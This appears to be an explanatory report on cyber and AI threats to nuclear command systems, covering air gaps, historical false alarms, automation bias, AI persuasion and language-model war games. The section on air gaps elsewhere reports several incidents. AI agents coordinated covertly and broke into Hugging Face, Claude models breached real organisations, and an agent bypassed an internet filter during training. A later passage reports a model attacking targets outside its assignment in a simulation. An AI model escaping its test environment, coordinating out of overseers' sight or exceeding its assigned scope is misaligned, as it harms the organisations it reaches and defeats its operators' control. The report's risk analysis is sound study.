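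Many senior officers considered the cyber threat to the command system "fairly minimal". In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, Herbert Lin, a Stanford cyber security researcher, attributes this view to the system's wiring, which is a better explanation than its age. The system is largely separate from other military and civilian networks, and its parts connect point to point, over dedicated lines to particular other parts. Even newly built parts follow this old layout. An intruder in one part would therefore have few routes to the rest.

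Weinstein was talking about land-based missiles and Rossi about a single message system. Neither officer claimed that all of NC3 was isolated. The analysis Weinstein mentioned is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which connections the engineers examined.

### Links the system cannot do without

A nuclear command system must receive warnings and send orders, so total isolation would make it useless. Cortino and Murphy describe a communications network that uses both government and commercial infrastructure, including phone lines, undersea cables and satellites. Hays (2026) adds in *On the Precipice* that the command aircraft communicate by satellite and several kinds of radio, and that the E-6B can trail a long wire antenna to reach submarines. Radio links have no cable to unplug, so their protection depends on codes, including the crews' sealed authenticators.

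Equipment also needs repairs, updates and new parts. The Air Force keeps SACCS running with civilian specialists who mend circuit boards under a microscope, because it cannot simply buy replacements. Elsewhere the Pentagon buys off-the-shelf hardware and software. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, warned in a Gulf News opinion article, *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, that the United States lacked adequate control over its suppliers and used such products in critical networks. Anything hidden in a product before delivery would be inside the air gap once the product was installed.

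The table sets out the main links, with the barrier that would remain if each one failed.

| Link | Why the force needs it | What an intruder might cause | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites and radars | Leaders have to learn of an attack | A false or missing warning | A second type of sensor, and the president's judgement |
| Radio and satellite links to crews | Orders have to reach submarines, aircraft and control centres | A lost, delayed or false message | Codes, sealed authenticators and the crews |
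| Airborne launch control | An attack may destroy the control centres on the ground | Interference with the backup | The aircraft's crew and the controls on board |
| Maintenance and software updates | Parts wear out and programs need changes | A hidden change that arrives with an approved one | Inspection, and a second person watching the work |
| Suppliers | The armed forces do not make most of their own electronics | A weakness planted before delivery | Testing, and barriers that use different parts |

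In most rows, the remaining barrier includes a person, who may have no way of knowing that the link has failed. This is a particular problem with false data in warning systems.

Lin also points out that an adversary might still reach a weapon system disconnected from military networks by gaining physical access to it. With an air gap, security depends more on guards, locks and staff vetting than on network defences. Nuclear forces are good at these by most standards, although 91 officers in the missile force that Weinstein described as secure had just been implicated in cheating on routine tests.

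### Flaws that investigators found

In Wyoming in 2010, a badly fitted circuit card, not an intruder, cut off a squadron's crews from their 50 missiles. Weinstein told CBS News that the crews had lost "status monitoring" for a little under an hour, which he called serious but not dangerous because of the weapons' safety features. Blair, however, wrote that the crews could neither have fired the missiles on a president's order nor seen whether someone else was trying to launch them, and that officials at first thought hackers might have broken in.

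The two men were answering different questions. Weinstein was asked about danger from the weapons, and nothing in the public record suggests that any missile came closer to launching. Blair was concerned with control, which the crews had lost. The incident is weak evidence that an outsider could get in, but better evidence that officers may be unable to tell a broken part from an attack while the failure is under way.

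The Air Force soon found the faulty card. According to Blair, President Obama then told investigators to look for similar weaknesses, and they found that hackers could have used internet connections at the Minuteman silos to shut down the missiles' guidance systems. Repairs would have taken days or weeks. Blair says the government corrected the flaw, which had gone unnoticed for years.

He also says that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon found that outsiders might have been able to take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy responded by changing its procedures so that submarine crews would no longer accept an unexpected launch order unless they could verify it through a second source. This is presumably why a submarine would surface to confirm such an order. The Navy could not isolate submarines from radio, so it added a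 check that would still work if outsiders controlled the transmitter.

Blair knew launch procedures unusually well, but his account of both flaws rests on his own interviews with officials he does not name, and no published document confirms the details. His reference to internet connections at the silos is hard to reconcile with Weinstein's statement that "We're not up on the Internet". The Air Force may have removed the connections before Weinstein spoke in 2014, or Blair may have used "internet" loosely for some other network. Blair was also a founder of Global Zero, a group opposed to nuclear weapons, and used these cases to argue for taking missiles off high alert. None of this makes his account false, but it is reason to treat the details with caution.

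If Blair is right, the flaws threatened different halves of the always/never requirement. The Minuteman flaw could have stopped an authorized launch, while the transmitter flaw could have helped someone send an unauthorized order, though that person would also have needed codes that crews would accept. The public evidence that hackers could disable nuclear forces is stronger than the evidence that they could launch a weapon. Futter, a British scholar of cyber threats to nuclear weapons, quotes a Global Zero commission that asked, without claiming to know the answer, whether intruders could cross air gaps and send launch orders to crews or even to the weapons.

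### The Defense Science Board's warning

In January 2013, after an 18-month study, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon concluded that the United States "cannot be confident" that its critical information technology would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-funded opponent, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The finding applied to military computers in general. The panel blamed a reliance on "inherently insecure" designs and said that the Pentagon and its contractors had already suffered "staggering losses" of information about the design of their systems.

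The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) is advice, not official policy. Its main finding concerned the whole military, not launch systems in particular. But the board did not assume that isolation kept nuclear forces safe. According to The National Interest's *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (2013), the board wanted the government to ensure that these forces could withstand a cyber attack.

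A later task force of the board went further and advised that new nuclear weapon systems should not be "networked by default", Federal News Network reported. Engineers would then have to justify each connection, whereas they usually have to justify leaving one out. James Miller, one of the task force's chairmen, told senators that American strike forces had to keep working "even after the most advanced cyber attack", and that this was "not a simple task".

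Congress's defence act for 2018 also required the defence secretary to assess the cyber resilience of the nuclear command system every year. Such assessments can find flaws only in the parts they examine. When congressional auditors reviewed the Pentagon's tests of weapons under development, they found that it had not tested every system, that it could not get access to some companies' software, and that testers had skipped some checks because they would have interrupted operations. The auditors were describing weapons, not NC3, but a command system is even harder to interrupt for testing because it must stay on all the time.

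### What modernisation changes

The Pentagon cannot keep the old equipment forever. On the 2014 visit, CBS News found an outer blast door at the control centre that staff had propped open with a crowbar. It could not close because of a broken part and had been out of order for years. Officers complained that they sometimes could not hear one another on the telephone or dial out. In 2019 the head of Strategic Command called the whole command system reliable and effective but said this would be in question within about a decade. Relying on obsolete machinery for isolation protects the "never" half of the requirement for a while, but makes the "always" half harder to meet as the equipment ages.

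The Air Force is changing SACCS, among other systems. Oakes reports in the Air Force article *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* that the system's central IBM computer had run without interruption in the same place for more than 40 years. The Air Force was building a new data centre for SACCS in Nebraska. As SACCS begins to use commercial systems, staff at a new operations centre will watch the network for intruders. Rossi, who had attributed the old system's security to its lack of an IP address, warned in the article that it was "dangerous to assume" his unit could operate commercial systems in the same way.

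The wider plan is to replace the point-to-point wiring. Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2014 that the military was moving to a "networked IP-based" system for national command. The work was still under way in May 2026, when Cortino and Murphy wrote that the Pentagon was upgrading its nuclear communications to rely on internet-like networks and digital services, which it might not have tested for all the conditions of a nuclear war.

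An internet-like network need not touch the internet. It can use the same technical rules on private, encrypted lines. It also has a real military advantage, because messages can take another route when an attack destroys part of the network. The cost is that more parts can reach one another. If 250 components all shared one network with no internal barriers, the number of pairs that could exchange data would be:

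250 × 249 ÷ 2 = 31,125

With point-to-point wiring, only the pairs that engineers had deliberately joined could communicate. In practice, the designers of a modern network would block most of the 31,125 pairs, but generally with software settings. Unlike a missing cable, those settings can be wrong or be changed remotely.

Land-based missiles will go through the same change. The Air Force plans to start replacing Minuteman with a new missile, Sentinel, in 2029. It is also replacing the launch equipment on the E-6B aircraft with a version that will work with both missiles. Old and new equipment will therefore operate together for years. Hays thinks cyber risk grows where the two connect. Older analogue parts are less exposed to some modern attacks, but connecting them to digital ones creates interfaces where malicious software or false signals could get in.

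Lin worries at least as much about complexity as about connections. Every added function brings more code, and more code usually means more flaws. He gives the example of the F-35, a fighter that will carry nuclear bombs for NATO and needs at least eight million lines of code. Old systems have also had decades of use in which faults were found and fixed, and a new system can only gain that experience by running for just as long. Lin proposes running the old and new command systems side by side for a long time and comparing their outputs, though he admits this would be expensive.

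He also objects to sharing equipment between nuclear and conventional forces. The Pentagon wants to connect sensors and weapons from all its services in one network, and a senior general said in 2020 that this project and NC3 were intertwined. Shared equipment saves money and gives commanders a fuller picture. It also gives an intruder targeting only conventional forces a way into systems that support nuclear ones, perhaps by accident.

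### Air gaps in other places

Air gaps have failed elsewhere, even where the owners took them very seriously. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers had no internet connection. In 2008 another program infected classified American military networks, an incident that a deputy defence secretary later called the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time.

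Lin is sceptical of claims that networks are separate. After the discovery in 2020 that hackers had compromised SolarWinds software, the US Energy Department said that the damage was confined to its business networks and had not affected those used for nuclear weapons work. Lin replied that cyber security specialists often find such networks less separate than their owners believe, and that carelessness often lets adversaries cross even a real air gap. He was writing about the department that looks after the warheads, not about the military's launch systems.

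Several incidents in 2026 involved AI systems in test environments that their developers had believed to be closed. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

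Anthropic had this problem too. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had configured wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September one of OpenAI's agents got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

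None of these environments resembled a launch control centre. AI developers often use software to separate their tests from the internet and need to change the arrangements frequently, while missile crews use dedicated cables that have been in the ground for decades. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of whether an AI could reach a missile, but they show that competent organisations can be wrong about whether a system is isolated and may learn of the mistake from somebody outside. A claim that a system is cut off is based on what its designers intended or what inspectors found on the day they looked, and it can become false when someone changes a setting.

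### What a test range can show

AI systems are quickly getting better at hacking. One common measure of progress, developed by METR, is the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that this length was doubling about every 4.2 months. Models' results on the institute's own cyber tasks were ahead of the earlier trend.

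In September 2026 the institute reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with the model's cyber safety filters switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their suppliers. It completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The result is relevant to command systems because suppliers are one of the links that an air gap does not cut, and because the model went beyond its instructions.

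A simulated network is a poor stand-in for NC3. Its designers build it from the kinds of software that models have seen in training, and they usually make sure that a solution exists. Much of NC3 uses rare equipment with little public documentation, and an intruder might find no route from one part to the next. Even a model that broke into every computer would not have turned the launch keys. A good score on a test range therefore shows that a model can find and exploit flaws in systems of that kind, but nobody can convert the score into a probability of breaking into a nuclear command system.

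No AI model is publicly known to have broken into a nuclear command system, but this is weak evidence that these systems are secure. Nobody outside government could lawfully run the test, and a government that ran it would keep the result secret.

### Why an intruder cannot practise on the real system

A simulation can be restarted after a failure, but a live nuclear network cannot. An intruder who makes a mistake there may be noticed, and the defenders can then close the route, change the codes and search for anything left behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time. On a test range, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Now suppose that on the real network every failed attempt has an even chance of discovery, and that discovery ends the campaign. The chance of succeeding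 before discovery is:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

An intruder's chance of success never rises above about 18 per cent, however patient the intruder is. Failure may also have far worse consequences than losing access. The country that owns the network might take the intrusion for the start of a war, which gives any government a strong reason not to experiment.

This argument has weak points. An intruder could practise on a copy, as the makers of Stuxnet reportedly did with Iran's centrifuges. Making a copy requires detailed knowledge of the original, but the Defense Science Board's report of "staggering losses" of design information suggests that adversaries may already have some of that knowledge. Modernisation also makes copying easier, because anyone can buy a commercial product that a new system uses and study it for years without risk. Nobody could buy a 1970s command computer with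 its specialised attachments and be sure that it matched the Air Force's.

The argument also assumes that an intruder fears the consequences, as a government does. An AI program that had escaped its operators' control might not fear them, or might misjudge them. An intruder who wanted only to cause confusion would not need much practice.

### Could a government isolate the system if it tried?

Some writers on AI think nuclear command systems could be cut off from outside networks. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney doubts that a country with an AI far more capable than people could disarm a nuclear rival, partly because nuclear command systems "can be thoroughly air-gapped" against attacks meant to disable them. He offers no evidence for this claim, which takes up one sentence of a long article about something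 else.

Delaney's claim is about what governments could do, while Lin describes what the Pentagon is doing, so they do not directly contradict each other. A government might well isolate a small system with few users and few tasks, such as the simple backup that Lin recommends. It would be harder to isolate more than 250 components, many of which exist to communicate with something else.

Delaney is also concerned with attacks that would stop a country from retaliating, and these are harder than attacks that cause a single launch. To disarm a country, an intruder would have to disable nearly all its forces. Suppose that a country has ten separate nuclear command networks, and that each has a one in ten chance, independently, of containing a way in that its owners do not know about. The chance that all ten do is:

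0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

But the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or about 65 per cent

With the same imperfect air gaps, a disarming attack would almost certainly fail, but at least one network would probably still have a way in. The figures are invented, and a disarming attack would be much more likely to succeed if the networks shared equipment. The figures also do not give the odds of a launch, since an intruder in one network would still face codes, keys and crews. But they show how Delaney can be right about deterrence without having shown that isolation prevents an unauthorised launch. To prevent one, a state has to rely mainly on the barriers that remain after an intruder gets in.

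An intrusion could also contribute to a war without getting past those barriers, if a president misread it and decided to launch. Lin points out that spies and saboteurs break into computers by the same methods, so a country that finds a foreign program in its command system cannot tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. In a crisis, its leaders might assume sabotage and fear that they were about to lose the ability to retaliate. Cortino and Murphy add that AI-assisted attacks on parts of the system could look like an attempt to disable it, and that the blame might fall on the wrong country.

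## Could AI mislead the people who hold the keys?

A president who believes a false report can give a launch order that passes every check, because the codes and keys show only that an order is valid. Even without AI, warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks, and people had to recognise the error within minutes.

### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD indicated a huge Soviet missile attack. A congressional investigator later described the apparent attack as far worse than Pearl Harbor, according to UPI (2019). Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the command aircraft meant for the president took off without him. Six minutes later, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

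Officers had doubted the warning from the start. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives two reasons: relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, and the radar sites told the warning centre they could see no attack.

The attack shown on the screens was an exercise. According to the Union, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a working NORAD computer, and the system then sent the data across the command network. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the false alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system, and NORAD's commander later said the exact failure could not be reproduced.

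It is also unclear how close the alarm came to reaching the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, said a call woke him with news of an attack and he was about to ring Carter when the alarm proved false. General William Odom's notes from the time, published in 2020, cast doubt on this story. Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

The following year a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. On 3 June 1980 screens at American command posts showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents. Bomber crews began to man their aircraft again, but the strange numbers made the operators suspicious. Three days later the computers produced almost the same warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, records that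 officers handled it without the emergency conference call they had held on 3 June. Even so, some bomber crews started their engines.

The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but his superiors relied on his judgement of the warning, and he told them it was false. In later interviews he said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the heat of rocket engines. The story became public only in the 1990s,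 and much of it depends on Petrov's memory.

The operators in 1980 were suspicious because the numbers were absurd, and Petrov was suspicious because an attack with five missiles made no military sense. Neither reason would have helped much in 1979, since the people who write exercises try to make them realistic. Operators recognised that alarm as false because the tape had not affected the other sensors. A deliberate deception would probably look more like the 1979 tape than like the broken chip of 1980. A forger who knew how Petrov had reasoned would simulate several hundred missiles. Petrov's reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack by five missiles.

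### Why calm relations and a second sensor matter

Some invented numbers show why the doubters in 1979 had good reasons. Suppose that on a quiet day the chance of a real surprise attack is one in a million. Suppose also that a sensor system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm one day in 1,000. If it raises an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is:

0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001, or about one in 1,000

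In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that day might be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The same alarm would then be as likely to be true as false. The table adds a second, equally reliable sensor system and shows the chance that an attack is real when every system reports one.

| Systems reporting an attack | Quiet day | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 per cent | 50 per cent |
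| Two, with independent faults | 50 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Two, if a tenth of each one's false alarms also affect the other | 1 per cent | 91 per cent |

When two independent warning systems agree in a crisis, they are wrong only about once in 1,000 times. If they share a tenth of their false alarms, they are wrong about once in 11 times. Anything that feeds false data to both systems can cause shared false alarms, such as a training tape, a forger or a faulty AI program that combines their results.

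The table also shows how a forged video could do harm without interfering with any sensor. If the video convinced a president that an enemy was about to attack, the second column of figures would apply instead of the first, and a single faulty sensor might then be enough to cause a launch.

### What do the false alarms prove?

Optimists can point out that people caught the mistake every time. But the cases are few. UPI counts three American false alarms in May and June 1980, which makes five with those of 1979 and 1983. Suppose that each had the same chance *p* of ending in a launch. The highest value of *p* that would still let all five end safely one time in 20 is given by:

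(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.45

Five safe outcomes therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a 45 per cent chance that each alarm would cause a launch. The true chance was surely much lower, because the published accounts describe several layers of people who had not yet been convinced. With 100 such alarms and no launch, the same calculation would put the upper limit at about 3 per cent.

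A more awkward problem with the evidence is that if one alarm had led to a nuclear war, there might be no historians to add it to the list. People who study the record would therefore find only safe outcomes, whether the danger had been small or large. Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, similarly says in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is because of "survivorship bias".

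The alarms prove that false warnings can get through a system with good equipment and trained staff more than once. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The alarms also show that responses can be reversed. Bomber crews who start their engines can switch them off again, although an enemy who noticed the preparations might take them for the start of an attack.

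### Where AI could enter the decision

AI could influence what a president believes at several points. In early warning, it could tell rocket engines from fires and sunlight, combine satellite and radar data, and help officers decide how confident to be in a warning. In intelligence work, it could search images and intercepted messages for signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. Closer to the decision, it could draft options or predict the enemy's response.

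Armed forces already use such tools in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which uses AI to identify targets. With it, a 20-person targeting team in the 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a team of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

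That speed would be attractive in a warning centre, where time is shortest. It also means that fewer people see each piece of evidence and have a chance to notice something odd. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody was handing a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but such systems were already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists".

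The president has about seven minutes to deliberate, which leaves little time for checking, and a one-minute briefing cannot include much of the evidence. If a program had helped to turn "medium confidence" into "high confidence", the president might not know, and could hardly examine its work in the time left. Analysts would probably need longer than that to tell whether a video was genuine or whether an AI summary had left out an important report.

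### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In 2003, faults in the American Patriot air-defence system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units that operated the system routinely left it on its automatic settings.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. Telling officers to be more sceptical of computers would therefore cause some disasters as well as preventing others.

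*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. The researchers recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some received no advice. The rest then received advice from either an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

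After receiving advice, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. How often they did so for an AI program depended on how familiar they were with AI:

- **Least familiar:** 19 per cent changed their answer.
- **Moderately familiar:** the figure rose to a peak of 29 per cent.
- **Most familiar:** it fell back to 22 per cent.

Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. If so, the result is worrying, because most political leaders probably know a little about AI. People followed the AI program more readily than the human analyst when the source was still in testing, but preferred the human when it was thoroughly tested.

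These percentages measure reliance on advice, which was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. They probably understate how persuasive the advice was, because some of it must have agreed with the participant's first answer and given them no reason to change it. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures of aircraft, with no lives at stake.

Soldiers may do better. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias and better at judging when to trust the program. The researchers suggest that military training and lessons on AI may explain this, but cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted took part, and none had yet commanded troops in a war.

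Making a warning program more accurate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate program than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators would trust a warning program that had been right for 20 years, so its first serious mistake might be the hardest to catch.

### Forgery and persuasion

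A forgery made without AI has already misled someone with influence over nuclear weapons. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a fake news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear attack. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defence ministry said the story was false. AI makes it easier to add a convincing voice or face. In March 2022 a forged video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, and he quickly denied it. If a better forgery appeared during a missile warning, there would be much less time to deny it.

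AI can also persuade people in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first appeared as a preprint in June 2026, and they have since revised it. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

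AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than a group of 56 elite debaters that included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. When 43 of them returned after practising against the same AI, it still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did. In a separate test, AI increased charity donations, compared with a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

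The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the returning debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

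In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help little in a nuclear crisis, because a false belief would only have to last until the launch order went out.

Other limits of the study matter more. The participants were strangers to the persuader and had agreed to chat about ordinary politics. A 14-minute conversation is twice as long as the time a president would have for deliberation during an attack. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI still has to reach its target, and an outside chatbot has no obvious way into a president's emergency conference. An AI tool that analysts and advisers used every day would have far more opportunity, since it could shape their view of an enemy over months.

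A president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, so deception is most dangerous when it targets the president. Persuading a missile crew would achieve much less, because its two officers cannot launch anything on their own.

### What language models do in simulated crises

If advisers consult language models, it matters what those models tend to recommend. Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

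The 95 per cent figure in news reports is the share of games (20 out of 21) in which at least one side made a tactical nuclear strike, usually on a military target. A King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), added to the confusion by using the same percentage for threats and displays. Payne's paper contains both figures, because both sides also made nuclear threats or displays in 95 per cent of games.

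Claude used tactical weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's choice to the highest level. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

A count of games makes nuclear use look more common than a count of decisions would. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 32 choices. If each choice had only a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be:

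1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48, or 48 per cent

The models were more aggressive than that, but the game's rules encouraged aggression. The player who escalated further generally gained territory. The most serious nuclear threats counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, both players were told that failing to act first "means certain destruction". Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

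His finding about deadlines may be more useful than the headline figure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. But a president deciding before missiles land also faces a deadline, and testing a model without time pressure might not show what it would recommend in that situation.

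*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, produced very different results. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers gave versions of these to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so much of the difference comes from how the researchers posed the question.

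The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others, which an adviser who asked only once could not know. The models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though this gap may partly reflect real differences in policy.

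Neither study shows what a leader would do. Nothing was at stake in the models' choices, and no leader received their advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so it is unclear whether 2 per cent is more or less than experienced officials would choose. They cite a separate war game without nuclear options in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that result also concerns only what models recommend. For bad advice to cause a launch, it would have to reach a president and change the president's mind, and no published experiment has measured either step with real leaders.

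### Would a leader defer to a machine?

AI Frontiers argued that politicians trust their own judgement too much to follow a machine blindly. Horowitz and Kahn offer some support for this, noting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. A president who knew a chatbot had recommended a nuclear strike would very likely want a second opinion.

But a president may never face that choice. The president would be trusting a general who reported high confidence, and the general would be trusting a warning team that had used a program to sort the data. Horowitz and Kahn observe that fairly junior staff, not senior officials, carry out identification tasks like the one in their experiment. Automation bias among these staff could affect a launch decision even if the president distrusted computers completely.

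### Could AI catch false alarms?

AI might also have prevented some of the scares. A simple program could have rejected a report of two missiles, then none, then 200. A better one could compare satellite and radar data in seconds and alert officers if the two disagreed, leaving the president more time to think. Unlike a crew, it would not get tired or frightened.

The 1979 tape would have been a harder test. There have been no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train a warning program largely on simulations. A program trained this way could easily mistake an exercise for an attack.

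If officers let the program only raise doubts about a warning, its mistakes make a launch on a false warning less likely, but they could also delay the response to a real attack. If officers also let it raise confidence in a warning, its mistakes can make a false one more convincing. Governments worried mainly about accidents would prefer a program that only raises doubts, while those that fear a surprise attack might not accept it.

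### Separate sensors and more time

Officers' best protection against deception by an AI is evidence that the AI has not handled. Satellites and radars provide such evidence only while their data stay separate. If one AI program combined the data and gave officers a single answer, a fault in that program could make both sensors appear to agree. Officers could avoid this by keeping a direct view of each sensor's data and asking for two separate reports before calling the president. These checks would take time and staff that AI is supposed to save.

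Leaders can also check with people outside the warning system. A call to the other government could expose a forged video within minutes if each side believed the other, but that trust is uncertain in a crisis. Each side would also need to authenticate the other's voice, now that AI can imitate voices.

More time would help with every kind of false evidence. Missile submarines at sea are hard to find, so a president who trusts them to survive does not have to decide before the first warhead lands. Waiting until then would add about ten minutes to the seven in Blair's timeline. If the president waited for confirmed nuclear explosions, a false missile warning alone could not lead to a launch.

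Waiting is risky because the land-based missiles might be destroyed in their silos, and an attack on the capital could kill the president before any order went out. A state with few submarines, or with enemies close by, would find it harder to wait. Some military planners also argue that the threat of an early launch helps to deter an attack.

In 1979, six minutes were enough to expose the error because the false data had not reached every sensor. A deception that corrupted several sources at once would take longer to expose, and no one can predict how long.

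## Would any state let a machine launch?

A government can remove the air gaps, keys and locks that protect its own nuclear weapons and let a machine order a launch. The Soviet Union built a system in the 1980s that partly automated the launch order, and two American writers have argued that the United States needs a similar one.

### Launch controls outside the United States

Other nuclear states may not use the keys, coded locks and crew votes that the United States chose. Fifty specialists met at Stanford University in January 2019 to compare national command systems. The Nautilus Institute's report of the meeting, *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019), describes systems that differ in technology, government and culture and have no common performance standards.

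Nuclear-armed states are more alike in who can order a launch. Wellerstein found that in practically every one, a single leader appears to hold that authority. He also notes that no other nuclear power has released as much about its procedures as the United States, so the table below marks anything that relies on indirect or old reports as uncertain.

| Country | Who can order a launch | Physical barrier | Warheads stored apart from missiles? |
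|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The prime minister | Several crew members must act together; no coded lock on the missiles | No, on submarines at sea |
| France | The president | Codes (details uncertain) | No, on submarines at sea; uncertain for aircraft |
| Russia | The president, probably with at least one other official | Launch equipment that cannot carry an order until leaders enable it | No, for missiles in silos |
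| China | The top party and military leadership (exact procedure uncertain) | Uncertain | Traditionally yes; uncertain for newer silos and submarines |
| India | The prime minister, through a political council | Uncertain | Probably, for most land-based missiles |
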